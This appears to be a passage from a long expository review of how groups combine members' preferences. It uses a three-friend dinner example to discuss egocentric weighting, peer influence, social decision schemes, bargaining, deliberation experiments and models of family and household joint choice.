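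Talking may make the difference, since friends can convey how sure they are better than a number on a screen can. The boys also shared the result, learned after every trial who had been right, and could not finish a trial without each other's consent. Any of these could have reduced egocentrism, and Haller and colleagues did not vary them separately. Friends who talk until they agree are closer to these pairs, but if Anna hears everyone out and then books, the situation is closer to the advice experiments.

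### Do other people's choices change what a person likes?

If Ben and Cara both choose Italian, Anna may go along with them while still wanting Thai, or she may come to like Thai less. Narayan, Rao and Saunders (2011), in *How Peer Influence Affects Attribute Preferences*, tried to tell these apart. They asked 70 business students to make 22 choices among electronic book readers that differed in brand, price, weight, screen, storage and the number of books available, and used those choices to estimate how much each student cared about each feature. The students also said which classmates would influence such a purchase. About two weeks later, the students made the same choices while seeing what those classmates had chosen.

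The model that best predicted the second set of choices treats a student's new preference for a feature as a blend of her old one and the average of her peers' old ones. The share that stays with her old preference is

k / (k + number of peers),

where k is the number of peers whose preferences would together count as much as her own. The value of k differed widely between features.

| Feature | k | Share kept with 1 peer | With 9 peers | With 69 peers |
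|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the device | 12.8 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Price | 28.9 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Kindle brand | 36.6 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Screen resolution | 181.5 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Average of all features | | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

The typical student named nine peers and gave her own preferences a share of 0.77, compared with 0.1 if she had counted everyone equally. But she was choosing a device for herself, so she had no duty to count them equally. The figures for 1 and 69 peers come from the formula, which assumes that each extra peer matters less than the one before, and only six students named 40 or more.

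In a rival model, students' own tastes stay fixed, and a device becomes more attractive when classmates choose it. This model predicted 79 per cent of the test choices correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the blending model and 73 per cent for a model with no peer influence. So the students appear to have changed their preferences rather than merely followed the crowd. The ten students who named no peers made much the same choices both times, which suggests that the two-week gap did not cause the shift.

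If this also happens at dinner, the others' opinions can change the ratings the group is trying to combine. Suppose that hearing Ben and Cara lowers Anna's own rating of Thai from 9 to 8. She would then give up less by choosing Italian than her first rating suggests, and an observer who still used the 9 would think her more self-sacrificing than she was. But the evidence for such a change is limited. The students were imagining a purchase, and most of them did not own a reader, so their peers' choices may have taught them which features were useful. Diners have usually eaten Thai food before, so they may have less to learn from each other.

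A second experiment, in which 140 students considered the value of satellite navigation in mobile phones, supports the idea that settled tastes move less. Some students read that they would use the feature exactly five times a year, and others that they would use it between 0 and 10 times, with every number equally likely. All of them then saw the choices of two fictitious fellow students. The estimates of k imply that students who knew how often they would use navigation kept a share of 0.66 for their own preference, compared with 0.44 for those who did not know. Students also kept a larger share when the fictitious students' choices were erratic (0.62) than when those choices showed a clear view of navigation (0.52).

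### How a first preference colours new facts

People can also resist the facts that others bring to a discussion. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a task in which each group member starts with only some of the facts, and those facts point to the wrong option. Members could find the best option by pooling what they know, but they usually fail to. In most explanations, groups fail because their members spend the discussion repeating what everyone already knows or bargaining over their preferences.

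Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, replaced live discussion with a transcript. Participants received some facts about job candidates and then read a group discussion in which every fact came out. When their first facts had been misleading, most still failed to identify the best candidate. They judged facts that supported their first preference to be of higher quality than facts against it, and this bias explained why they stuck to their choice.

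The transcript might itself have misled readers, because it showed group members confirming facts that several of them already knew. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, therefore separated the reader's own preference from that of the group in the transcript. In one version of their task, the reader's own facts favoured candidate C and the fictitious members favoured B, while the best candidate was A.

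| Candidate | Reader's first facts (good, neutral, bad) | All the facts (good, neutral, bad) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 3 | 8, 1, 3 |
| C | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |

The reader later learned only good things about A and nothing good about C, so anyone counting good and bad points would switch to A at once. Faulmüller and colleagues conclude from this experiment and a second one that people cling to a first preference even without the group's support and without any discussion to read. By comparing their results with those of real groups, they estimate that almost half of all groups would miss the best option for this reason alone, even if the members shared every fact and coordinated perfectly.

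People need not be defending their egos when they do this. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people accept a fact that fits their view without much checking, but look more closely at one that conflicts with it and so tend to find flaws. If Cara says that the Thai restaurant has become very noisy, Anna may ask when Cara was last there, but she probably won't ask if Cara says that it has a new chef. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*, found that the bias was stronger among members of a majority when they judged facts that only one person had known beforehand. It also varied with how easily people could show that an answer was right.

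Even without egocentric weighting, Anna might steer the group wrongly. She could give all three ratings equal weight, but her own would be too high because she has dismissed the facts that should have lowered it.

### What carries over from fact to taste

Confidence seems to have much the same effect on judgements of fact and of taste. People moved less when they were surer of a number of coins and when they were surer how much they would use a feature. The same was true of judgements somewhere between the two. In *Integration of individual and social information for decision-making in groups* (Park, Goïame and colleagues, 2017), people read 52 murder cases, chose a prison sentence for each, and then saw the average sentence set by five or 20 other jurors. When the others were harsher, people with little confidence in their first sentence raised it to an average of 19.9 years, while those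 with more confidence raised it to 16.6. On average, people kept their first sentence in 24 of the 52 cases. If they had counted every juror equally, they would hardly ever have done so, because their own view would have had at most a fifth of the weight. But someone who believes in lenient sentences has less reason to defer to severe jurors than to people who have measured a distance.

The halfway benchmark assumes that both people are estimating the same quantity, so it does not apply here, because Ben's rating of Thai food is not an estimate of Anna's. When he says "I'd give it a 3", how Anna should respond depends on what she is judging. The figures below start from her guesses in the opening example, 6 for Ben and 6.5 for Cara.

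| What Anna is judging | Before Ben speaks | After he says 3 | Correct weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much she likes Thai | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| How much Ben likes Thai | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| The table's average rating of Thai | 7.17 | 6.17 | 0.24 |

In an experiment about distances, 0.24 would be heavy discounting, but here it is exactly what equal weighting requires, because Ben's rating is only one of three. Anna should move a little further if his dislike makes her think that Cara may not like Thai either.

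Experts also matter less in questions of taste. A trained adviser can correct Anna's count of coins, but his training doesn't help him judge whether she likes lemongrass. Bailey and colleagues cite a study in which people took more advice on a difficult factual estimate than on a matter of personal taste. Their own pooled results seem to show the opposite, since people moved 55 per cent towards neutral advisers on subjective or uncertain questions and 35 per cent on objective ones. But the first category included forecasts of share prices and ratings of service providers, where other people's opinions are evidence about the answer.

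Some remarks at the table do work like advice about a fact. If Ben says "Thai won't suit us", he and Anna are both judging how well the restaurant would please all three of them. Anna should then move about halfway towards his view, or further if he knows Cara's tastes better than she does.

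## What does the group end up choosing?

Anna's influence weight, her effect on the group's choice, depends on her own-weight, what the others want, and how the group decides, so someone can have a high own-weight and no influence.

Suppose the three friends know one another's ratings, and each of them gives their own rating a weight of 0.6.

| | Score for Thai | Score for Italian | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
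| Anna | 6.8 | 6.2 | Thai |
| Ben | 4.4 | 6.2 | Italian |
| Cara | 4.8 | 6.6 | Italian |
| Average | 5.33 | 6.33 | Italian |

If they vote, Italian wins by two to one. It would win however Anna voted, but Ben or Cara could change the result by switching, even though all three are equally egocentric.

If they average their scores instead, they get 5.33 and 6.33, the same as the averages of their original ratings. Each person takes the extra weight they give their own ratings equally from the other two, so the excesses cancel in the average. When a group averages its members' scores, egocentrism therefore changes the outcome only if some members are more egocentric than others or some members' scores count for more.

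### From first preferences to a group choice

Researchers can't see people's scores, but they can ask for first preferences before a discussion and then record what the group picks. In 1973 the psychologist James H. Davis (not the Davis who studied couples) proposed linking the two with a social decision scheme, which gives the probability of each group choice for every way the members' first preferences could divide. Gillett (1978), in *Collective Choice*, examined seven schemes. For three people choosing between Thai and Italian, three of the simplest schemes give these probabilities of choosing Thai.

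| First preferences | Majority | Proportionality | Equiprobability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Thai, 0 Italian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 Thai, 1 Italian | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 Thai, 2 Italian | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 Thai, 3 Italian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under proportionality, an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of supporters, as if the group followed a member drawn at random. Under equiprobability, every option with at least one supporter is equally likely. Anna is the only person who prefers Thai, so she has no chance of getting it under majority, one chance in three under proportionality and one in two under equiprobability, where she has as much influence as Ben and Cara together.

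A group's choices can differ from its members' preferences even if nobody changes their mind. If 60 per cent of people prefer Italian, randomly formed groups of five will choose it 60 per cent of the time under proportionality but 68 per cent of the time under majority rule. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) found no clear pattern in the experiments on whether groups or individuals are more biased, and applied Davis's model to biases in *Bias in Judgment*. Majority rule might explain the lack of a pattern, because a bias that affects 70 per cent of people would prevail in 84 per cent of groups of five, while one that affects 30 per cent would prevail in only 16 per cent. It is harder to predict whether groups amplify or reduce egocentrism, because each member's bias may favour a different option.

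Groups may also require more than a simple majority. Civilini, Anbarci and Latora (2021), in *Evolutionary game model of group choice dilemmas on hypergraphs*, simulated groups choosing between a safe and a risky option. They compared the results with data from six-person trial juries in the 1970s, which fitted a two-thirds rule better than a simple majority. Suppose a group of six takes a risk only if at least four members favour it. If 60 per cent of people favour the risk, such groups will take it 54 per cent of the time, and if 80 per cent favour it, 90 per cent of the time. The groups are more cautious than their members in the first case and bolder in the second. Friends who go to their usual restaurant unless most of them object may behave similarly, with the usual place as the safe option.

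Social decision schemes count only how many members favor each option, so a 9 from Anna has the same effect as a 7. Masthoff's students did not reason this way when they passed over a clip that two of the three viewers preferred. The schemes also treat members as interchangeable, so they can't show whose preferences determine the group's choice when members disagree to varying degrees.

### Which members move the group?

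Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, studied this with 130 students, in groups of five, at Harvard Business School's laboratory. In a gift-exchange game, another student could send a group up to 10 tokens, and the group then decided how many of its own 10 tokens to send back. The researchers tripled each gift before passing it on. In a lottery task, the group made ten choices between a fairly safe gamble, paying $6.00 or $4.80, and a risky one, paying $11.50 or $0.30. The chance of the higher prize varied from 0 to 90 per cent, and the number of safe choices measured the group's caution.

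Before each discussion, the members secretly wrote down what they would choose if they could decide for the group. Half the time, the researchers carried out one of these private choices in place of the group's, so people had good reason to answer honestly. The members then talked face to face, with no experimenter in the room and no voting rule. The researchers formed new groups twice, so everyone was in three groups in total.

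These private choices are not quite the same as personal preferences, because a person choosing for a group may already have taken the others into account. In one session, 15 students also chose for themselves alone, and their answers differed only slightly from their choices for the group.

Ambrus and colleagues ranked the five private choices in each group from lowest to highest and estimated how much the group's choice moved with each. If everyone had equal influence, every weight would be 0.20.

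| Member's private choice | Weight in gift exchange | Weight in lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (least generous or least cautious) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Second lowest | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second highest | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Highest (most generous or most cautious) | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The weights add up to about 1 in both tasks, so the group's choice was roughly a weighted average of its members' choices. The data ruled out both equal influence and a group that follows its median member. Ambrus and colleagues conclude that the median member has the greatest influence, but in gift exchange the three middle members had about equal weight, and the differences between them were much smaller than the margins of error. There is stronger evidence that groups mostly ignored the least and most generous members. In the lotteries, the most cautious member kept some influence, which the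 researchers suggest may be because arguments for caution are especially persuasive.

These weights favor the middle members, so an egocentric member gains little by exaggerating. If the most generous member had wanted to return five more tokens, the group would have returned only about 0.3 more, compared with one more if it had averaged its members' preferences.

Ambrus and colleagues show how bargaining could produce this pattern. In one model, a randomly chosen member proposes an option, which passes if three of the five accept it. If it fails, another member proposes something, but everybody dislikes delay. When people dislike delay strongly, they accept almost anything, so whoever is chosen to propose gets her way, and the average result is the mean of the members' preferred options. When they barely mind delay, the median member can hold out for an option very close to her own, because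 no proposal passes without her. When their dislike of delay is moderate, the members next to the median can get their own favourites accepted, while those at the extremes have to moderate their proposals. The model fits the experiment's results, but this was not a strict test because the experiment did not control how patient people were.

Certain people, such as confident talkers, could instead have more influence than others. Conjoint models of families assume something like this when they give a mother or a teenager their own weight. Ambrus and colleagues compared the two explanations by measuring how far each group's choice was from each member's. A member's rank in the group explained about 22 per cent of the variation in gift exchange and 36 per cent in the lotteries, compared with 16 and 20 per cent for fixed differences between individuals. This is weaker evidence than the table,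 because someone at the extreme of a group would be far from its choice even if everybody had equal influence.

The results also explain why the groups were less generous than their members. On average, groups returned 4.31 tokens fewer than they had received, while members privately chose to return 3.86 fewer. The median member's private choice was 4.21 fewer, almost the same as the group's. If five people want to return 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9 tokens, their average is 3, but a group that follows its middle members will return about 2. This can account for most of the gap between groups and their members, although psychologists have often explained such gaps by arguing that people behave more selfishly in groups or that selfish arguments are persuasive.

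### How well do first preferences predict the choice?

The members' private choices explained 77 per cent of the variation in group gifts and 51 per cent in group lottery choices. The first figure is probably too high. The researchers subtracted the gift the group had received from both the members' figures and the group's, so a large gift lowered both and made them look more closely related.

Prediction was much less successful when groups chose a holiday destination. In *Observing Group Decision Making Processes*, Delic, Neidhardt and colleagues (2016) asked 78 students at universities in Austria and the Netherlands to rate ten European cities from 1 to 5. The students then met in groups of two to four and agreed on one city. The researchers applied several aggregation rules to the ratings and checked how often each one picked the city the group had chosen. A random guess would be right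 one time in ten.

| Rule applied to the earlier ratings | Precision |
|---|---|
| Highest product of the ratings | 0.34 |
| Highest total | 0.33 |
| Highest median | 0.28 |
| Highest minimum (protect the worst-off member) | 0.20 |
| Highest single rating | 0.14 |

Delic and colleagues conclude that groups construct their preferences during the discussion, so no mechanical rule can fully predict the result. That may be true, but their measure of initial preferences was also coarse, and half of all ratings were 4 or 5. If everybody in a group rates Lisbon, Rome and Paris 5, the group could choose any of the three and still be following its ratings, but a rule that can't separate them will look inaccurate. With only 24 groups, the top two rules are also too close to rank.

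Most students were excited about their group's choice even when it was not their favourite city. The group chose the favourite of 38 students, 35 of whom were excited about the choice. Of the other 40, 27 were excited too. *Researching Individual Satisfaction with Group Decisions in Tourism* (Delic, Neidhardt and colleagues, 2017) extended the sample to 200 people in 55 groups. The further the group's choice was from a student's own ranking, the less satisfied the student was, but the correlation was only −0.35, so distance accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in satisfaction. Students who stayed satisfied without getting their first choice tended to be more outgoing, agreeable and open to new experiences, and less neurotic.

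The students were imagining a trip to one of ten attractive cities, so they had little at stake. Anna loses three points by eating Italian, whereas nobody in the study had to take a real holiday in a city they hated. People may also later persuade themselves that they like what the group chose.

### What talking adds

Discussion can change what people want as well as how they combine their wishes. Ambrus and colleagues had people choose lotteries as a group, then make their next private choices in a new group. These choices had moved about 39 per cent of the way towards the previous group's decision. In gift exchange, members moved about 18 per cent of the way when the same group played again. Most of the change came from people at the extremes, especially the most cautious.

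Nobody else in the group saw the private choices, so the students were probably not just being polite. Ambrus and colleagues take the change as evidence of persuasion, which is notable because people tend to judge new facts in light of their first preference. But some students may have understood the task better after talking about it. About 3 per cent of the individual lottery lists contained contradictory choices, while none of the groups' lists did.

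Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026), in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, looked more closely at why discussion changes people's minds. They put 240 people in Lyon, mostly students, into groups of five and randomly gave each member a position from richest to poorest. Each person privately ranked seven ways of sharing out money.

| Member | Most unequal division | Most equal division |
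|---|---|---|
| A | €26.50 | €11 |
| B | €16 | €11 |
| C | €11 | €11 |
| D | €5 | €11 |
| E | €1.50 | €11 |
| Total | €60 | €55 |

Then 175 participants discussed the options with their group in a written chat for ten minutes. The other 65 saw which divisions their group members had preferred and wrote an essay on their own about the arguments. Everyone ranked the divisions again for the same group, and then for a new group they had not talked to.

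Before the chat, 46 per cent of those who took part in it ranked the most equal division first. Afterwards 65 per cent did, and 55 per cent still did for the new group. The researchers also scored each person's full ranking from 0 (always preferred the less equal division) to 1 (always preferred the more equal one).

| Position | Before the chat | After the chat | With a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
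| Two richest members | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Middle member | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Two poorest members | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The average score rose from 0.52 to 0.71 among all the people who chatted, but only from 0.52 to 0.57 among those who wrote essays. Learning what others wanted and thinking about it therefore raised the score much less than talking to them did.

The richest members behaved as if the chat had lowered their own-weight, but mostly towards the people they had chatted with. When they met a new group, they mostly returned to their earlier behaviour. The middle members, who received €11 whatever happened, kept their more equal preferences. Ferreira and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the rich members' change to social identity, the attachment to a group that forms through talking, and the middle members' change mainly to arguments and to comparing themselves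 with others. They treat this breakdown as suggestive, partly because rich members may have needed to hear the arguments again before applying them to a new group.

The participants ranked the divisions privately and never had to agree on one, so the experiment shows how discussion changes the preferences that go into a joint choice, not the choice itself. Groups moved towards equality whatever their median member had first preferred, which a rule based on first preferences would not have predicted. Ambrus's groups, by contrast, were less generous than their average member. One likely reason is that their gifts went to an outsider, whereas the rich members in Lyon were giving up money for people they had just been talking to.

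### A committee with real money

Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, studied a committee of 38 residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, who had accepted invitations sent by lot. The committee considered 121 cultural projects and funded 43 of them with 378,901 Swiss francs. Before they met, members read about 30 proposals each at home and rated them on a four-point scale. On the morning of the decision day, the 36 members who attended each joined two discussion groups, which awarded points to projects for qualities such as helping newcomers. After seeing the groups' points, each member distributed 20 points of their own.

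Yang and Scheurer estimated which factors made a member more likely to give a project any of these 20 points. The table shows how the odds changed when each factor rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

| Factor | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The member's own rating at home | 1.69 |
| Points from the member's first discussion group | 1.70 |
| Points from the member's second discussion group | 1.86 |
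| Support from the other groups | 2.94 |
| More group support than the home ratings predicted | 0.38 |

If a project had a 10 per cent chance of getting a member's points, a higher home rating would raise it to about 16 per cent, and more support from other groups would raise it to about 25 per cent. Members' earlier opinions lasted through a morning of discussion. But home ratings had the smallest effect of the four factors that raised the odds, slightly smaller than that of the first discussion group. Yang and Scheurer conclude that discussion mattered most.

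Their last two estimates have to be read together, because a project that unexpectedly won the groups over would score highly on both. Multiplied, they give about 1.1 (2.94 × 0.38). If the two factors vary by similar amounts, surprise support hardly changed the odds, and the large effect came from projects that people had already liked at home. Yang and Scheurer suggest that members voted strategically, saving their points for projects that still needed them. One member reported ruling out everything that had already received very high group votes, so her final vote is a poor guide to her favourites.

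The effect of members' own discussion groups is also hard to interpret, because members helped to award their groups' points. Someone who arrived keen on a puppet theatre could have persuaded her group to support it and then voted for it herself. The analysis takes into account the rating she gave at home, but a four-point scale can't show exactly how keen she was.

Members had also decided how to split the budget between group points and individual votes. Their proposals for the groups' share ranged from 20 to 80 per cent but averaged 49.5, so they settled on half. In a survey afterwards, 32 members said which side they thought had more influence and what the split should be. Most still favoured about half, whichever side they named, so they did not seem to be adjusting the rule in their own favour.

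The rule affected how much a minority could achieve. It gave every member an equal share of a virtual budget and each discussion topic a share based on its importance. A project received funding only if its supporters' shares could cover the cost. Funding projects in order of points would have paid for 35 projects using individual votes alone, or 33 using group points alone. When a group funds many projects, people with unusual tastes can get something they want without winning a majority, but three friends choosing one restaurant can't divide the decision this way.

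### Pairs who cannot talk

People can also reach a joint choice without discussion. *Better together?* (Schwenke, Senftleben and Scherbaum, 2022) studied probability discounting, the tendency to value a reward less when it is uncertain. In a computer game, 29 pairs of students chose between a small coin they were sure to win and a larger one they might not win. They made some choices alone and others together. In the joint choices, both players steered the same figure with their own keyboards, and it could reach a coin only if they pressed the same keys. They sat back to back, wearing headphones, and could not communicate.

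Alone, the students chose the safe coin 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 56.3 per cent together. Pairs also chose the option with the higher expected value more often, 82.4 per cent of the time compared with 77.9 per cent. (The expected value is the size of the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it.)

The difference arose mainly when the two players wanted different coins, which happened in 19 per cent of the joint choices. In those cases, the pair chose the risky coin about 60 per cent of the time, whereas both proportionality and equiprobability predict 50 per cent for an evenly split pair. Ten extra points on 19 per cent of the choices comes to about 1.9 points overall, roughly the whole gap between the players' first key presses (58.0 per cent safe) and their joint decisions.

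In a second experiment with 60 pairs, only strangers showed a clear difference, choosing the safe coin 59.8 per cent of the time alone and 56.2 per cent together. Close friends and partners chose it 59.3 per cent of the time alone and 58.6 per cent together, a difference that could be due to chance. Ambrus's groups of five were slightly more cautious than their average member, so neither study supports a general rule that groups are bolder or more careful than individuals.

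In the first experiment, one player gave way immediately in 46 per cent of conflicts, and both players insisted at first in 41 per cent. In most of the rest, both switched at once and still disagreed. Pairs chose the option with the higher expected value in 72 per cent of the conflicts where someone gave way immediately, but in only 62 per cent of those where both insisted. This may be because the less certain player tends to yield, so the pair learns something about the strength of each preference without talking. That requires players to insist only when they have a good reason. A player who always held out would get her way more often, but her partner could no longer tell when she had a strong preference.

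## How should a model of group choice represent egocentric members?

A model of group choice needs to represent egocentrism only when it can change the result. In the dinner example, egocentrism made no difference when everyone had the same own-weight and the friends averaged their scores. The same is true for groups of any size.

Let uᵢ be member i's own rating of an option and n the size of the group. Her score for the option is

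Sᵢ = w·uᵢ + (1 − w) × (sum of the others' ratings) / (n − 1).

When we add up the scores, each rating appears once with a weight of w, in its owner's score, and n − 1 times with a weight of (1 − w)/(n − 1), in everyone else's. So

ΣSᵢ = Σ [w + (n − 1) × (1 − w)/(n − 1)]·uᵢ

= Σ [w + (1 − w)]·uᵢ = Σuᵢ,

and w has disappeared. The proof also covers projection if everybody projects equally, because w can then stand for the effective own-weight, which mixes the two.

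If own-weights differ, only the differences matter. Suppose Ben and Cara have the same own-weight and Anna has another. The group's total then gives her ratings a weight of

1 + (Anna's own-weight − the others' own-weight)

out of 3. Subtracting each person's rating of Italian from their rating of Thai gives +3 for Anna and −3 each for Ben and Cara, so Thai wins if Anna's total weight is above 1.5. Her own-weight must therefore exceed theirs by more than 0.5. If she has an own-weight of 0.9 and they have 0.6, the group still eats Italian food. If she has 0.6 and they think only of other people, with own-weights of 0, it eats Thai.

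Voting removes this protection. Suppose the three friends vote on going to a karaoke bar after dinner, which two of them would mildly enjoy (+1 each) and the third would hate (−6). The average is −1.33, so a group that averages will stay away. Each of the two who like karaoke scores the idea at

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (1 − 6)/2 = 3.5w − 2.5,

which is positive when w is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Above that point the proposal passes by two votes to one.

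An own-weight of 0.71 is high, but a lower one is enough when the conflict is milder. If the third person's dislike is −k, the vote passes once w exceeds (k − 1)/(k + 1). For a dislike of −2.5 that is 0.43, and averaging would still reject the idea. As the dislike approaches −2, where averaging becomes indifferent, the threshold falls to one third, which is the own-weight of someone who weighs all three members equally. Small amounts of egocentrism therefore matter in close cases. They also matter in groups that follow their middle members, as Ambrus's seemed to, because taking the middle score does not cancel out members' egocentrism the way averaging does.

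### Caring about the others' satisfaction

Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014), in *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, let members care about some people more than others. Each person j has an own preference for option a, which they write as uᴵⱼ(a), and divides a total weight of 1 between herself and the people she is connected to. Her weight on person k is wⱼₖ, and her own-weight is wⱼⱼ. In their local model, she cares about what her friends like:

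uⱼ(a) = Σₖ wⱼₖ·uᴵₖ(a).

In their global model, she cares about how satisfied they are overall, which depends in turn on how satisfied their own friends are:

uⱼ(a) = wⱼⱼ·uᴵⱼ(a) + Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼₖ·uₖ(a).

Each member's satisfaction now depends on everyone else's, so the equations have to be solved together. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Cara each put one third of their weight on their own taste and one third on each of the others' satisfaction. Solving the three equations gives each of them a final weight of one half on their own taste and one quarter on each of the others' tastes. Ben's satisfaction already includes some of Anna's, so part of the weight she puts on his satisfaction returns to her own taste. A researcher who asked people how much they cared about their friends' happiness, and treated the answers as weights on their friends' tastes, would underestimate how egocentric they were.

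In the local model, a person's weight in the group's total is the sum of the weights that everyone, including herself, gives her. Cancellation therefore requires these sums to be equal, as well as the own-weights. If all three friends have an own-weight of 0.4 but Ben and Cara both give the remaining 0.6 to Anna, her tastes have a total weight of 1.6, while theirs have 0.7 each. The group then chooses Thai because Ben and Cara give Anna's tastes so much weight, although she is no more egocentric than they are.

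Salehi-Abari and Boutilier showed how much this could matter by simulating networks of 1,000 people, a few of them with many connections. With own-weights of 0.25, five options and randomly drawn preferences, a system that counted only people's own tastes picked a different option from the empathetic models in more than half of the cases. On average, its choice fell short of the best option by 22 to 29 per cent of the gap between the best and worst options. Raising own-weights to 0.75 reduced disagreement between this simple system and the global model from 53 to 29 per cent of cases. With preferences taken from Dublin West ballots in Ireland's 2002 general election, the simple system disagreed with the empathetic models in 23 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the scoring rule.

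No human group made any of these choices, so the figures show what would follow if people cared about each other in this way. A group of three friends also has less room for one person to be much better connected than the rest.

The model has the practical advantage that people state only their own tastes and how much they care about each other. They don't have to guess what anyone else likes, so they can't project their own tastes onto others. But they have to state their tastes without considering the others. If Ben has already raised his rating of Thai food because he knows Anna loves it, the model will count her pleasure twice.

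### Influence weights in families

Marketing researchers usually work backwards from joint choices to find out whose preferences counted. Krishnamurthi (1988), in *Conjoint Models of Family Decision Making*, studied MBA students and their spouses choosing the student's job. From their judgements of hypothetical jobs, Krishnamurthi estimated how much each feature of a job was worth to each partner, and then combined the two sets of values in three ways. One was a simple average. Another gave each partner an influence weight θ:

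U_couple = θ·U_student + (1 − θ)·U_spouse.

The third combined them using a measure of how much the partners conflicted. Krishnamurthi then tested the models against the job the couple actually chose. This is a stricter test than most in this field, which ask people to choose among more hypothetical options.

A single θ gives a person the same influence over everything. According to Marcucci and colleagues, Arora and Allenby (1999) and later researchers measured influence separately for each product feature. Doing so can change the predicted choice. Suppose Anna and Ben are choosing between an expensive Thai restaurant and a cheap Italian one. Thai food is worth +4 to Anna and −2 to Ben, and a low price is worth +1 to her and +5 to him. With equal influence over both features, Thai food is worth 1 to the pair and a low price is worth 3, so they choose Italian. If Anna's influence over cuisine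 is 0.9 and their influence over price is still equal, Thai food is worth 3.4 and a low price is still worth 3, so they choose Thai.

Aribarg, Arora and Kang (2010), in *Predicting Joint Choice Using Individual Data*, tried to predict joint choices without observing any, since collecting data from whole groups is expensive and sometimes impossible. Their method combines what people state with what researchers infer from their choices. When people disagree, it distinguishes a person who revises her preference from one who concedes but keeps it. They report that the method had predictive validity in a study of 214 pairs of parents and teenagers choosing a mobile phone.

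Collecting joint data seems worth the trouble when researchers can do it. Marcucci and colleagues cite work by Molin and others on where households choose to live, in which models based on the whole group predicted better than models of separate individuals.

In *The influence of individuals in forming collective household preferences for water quality*, Rungie, Scarpa and Thiene interviewed 80 couples in Turin and Vicenza about tap water. The man and the woman each chose separately from eight sets of four supply contracts, which differed in features such as the taste of chlorine and the yearly cost, and then they chose together. The researchers analysed all 1,920 choices in one model, which treated each partner's tastes as unobserved causes of the joint decisions.

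This design can measure influence, but not egocentrism. For a couple who average their scores, Anna's influence is

θ = (1 + Anna's own-weight − Ben's own-weight) / 2.

Two partners each have an influence of one half whether their own-weights are both 0.9 or both 0.5. The individual choices are also ambiguous, because a water contract serves the whole household. A man choosing alone may already have allowed for his wife's dislike of chlorine, or for a dislike he wrongly attributes to her. If both partners allowed perfectly for each other's preferences, their separate choices would be identical, and no analysis could show whose preferences had shaped the joint choice.

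### Holding on to a starting position

The models so far leave out the discussion. Friedkin and Johnsen published one in 1990 in which people keep revising their opinions after hearing each other but never entirely let go of where they began. In each round,

new position = s × (average of the positions she hears) + (1 − s) × starting position,

where s is the person's susceptibility, the share of her opinion that comes from others. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier point out that their own model is mathematically a special case of this one. In their global model, the own-weight does the job of 1 − s.

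In the dinner example, the starting positions are +3 for Anna and −3 each for Ben and Cara, where a positive number favours Thai. If everyone gives equal weight to all three current positions, including their own, and has a susceptibility of 0.5, Anna settles at +1 and the other two at −2. The average stays at −1, so the group chooses Italian.

Now suppose Anna has a susceptibility of 0.2 and the others 0.8.

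| Round | Anna | Ben and Cara, each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 2.20 | −1.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2.36 | −0.76 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2.46 | −0.38 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Settled | 2.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The group chooses Thai after two rounds of discussion if it averages its members' preferences. If it votes, Italian wins until the sixth round, when Ben and Cara come to prefer Thai very slightly. A long discussion therefore helps the person whose preferences change least.

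Once the positions have settled, the average is

Σ(1 − sᵢ) × startᵢ / Σ(1 − sᵢ),

so each member's influence is proportional to 1 − s. Anna's is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, and the others have one sixth each. If everybody is equally susceptible, the average is just the average of the starting positions, whether they are all stubborn or all pliable. This is the same kind of cancellation as with own-weights.

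The example takes people's own tastes as their starting positions, which means that they walk in with an effective own-weight of 1. If they had already thought about each other, they would start closer together. With an effective own-weight of e for everyone, Anna starts at 6e − 3 and the others at −3e, and the settled average becomes

2/3 × (6e − 3) + 1/3 × (−3e) = 3e − 2.

Thai then wins only if e is above two thirds. With e at one third, all three start at −1 and already agree. So Anna's stubbornness gets her the Thai dinner only because everyone, including Ben and Cara, began by putting their own tastes first.

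The result also depends on what the positions mean. If Ben's move from −3 to +0.2 is a real change of taste, the group has made a good choice. If he has only stopped objecting, he will eat a meal he rates three points below the alternative, and people's initial ratings are the right ones for judging the outcome.

### Choosing where to meet

Transport researchers have tested some of these ideas on real outings. Most travel models predict where a person goes from that person's own travel time. In *Modeling joint eating-out destination choices incorporating group-level impedance*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2023) included the travel times of everyone in the group. They asked 57 people in Greater Tokyo about their latest meal out with each of their circles of friends, family or colleagues, 101 circles in all. With other restaurants that the circles often visited, this gave 261 choices among 119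 zones of the city.

In Han's study, models that used the group's average, median or longest travel time did up to 49 per cent better than the model that used only the respondent's. The size of the gain is uncertain, because *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (Lim, Sato and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Han's study, gives it as up to 32.2 per cent. But Lim and colleagues list several later studies of real outings that also favour models with group-level information.

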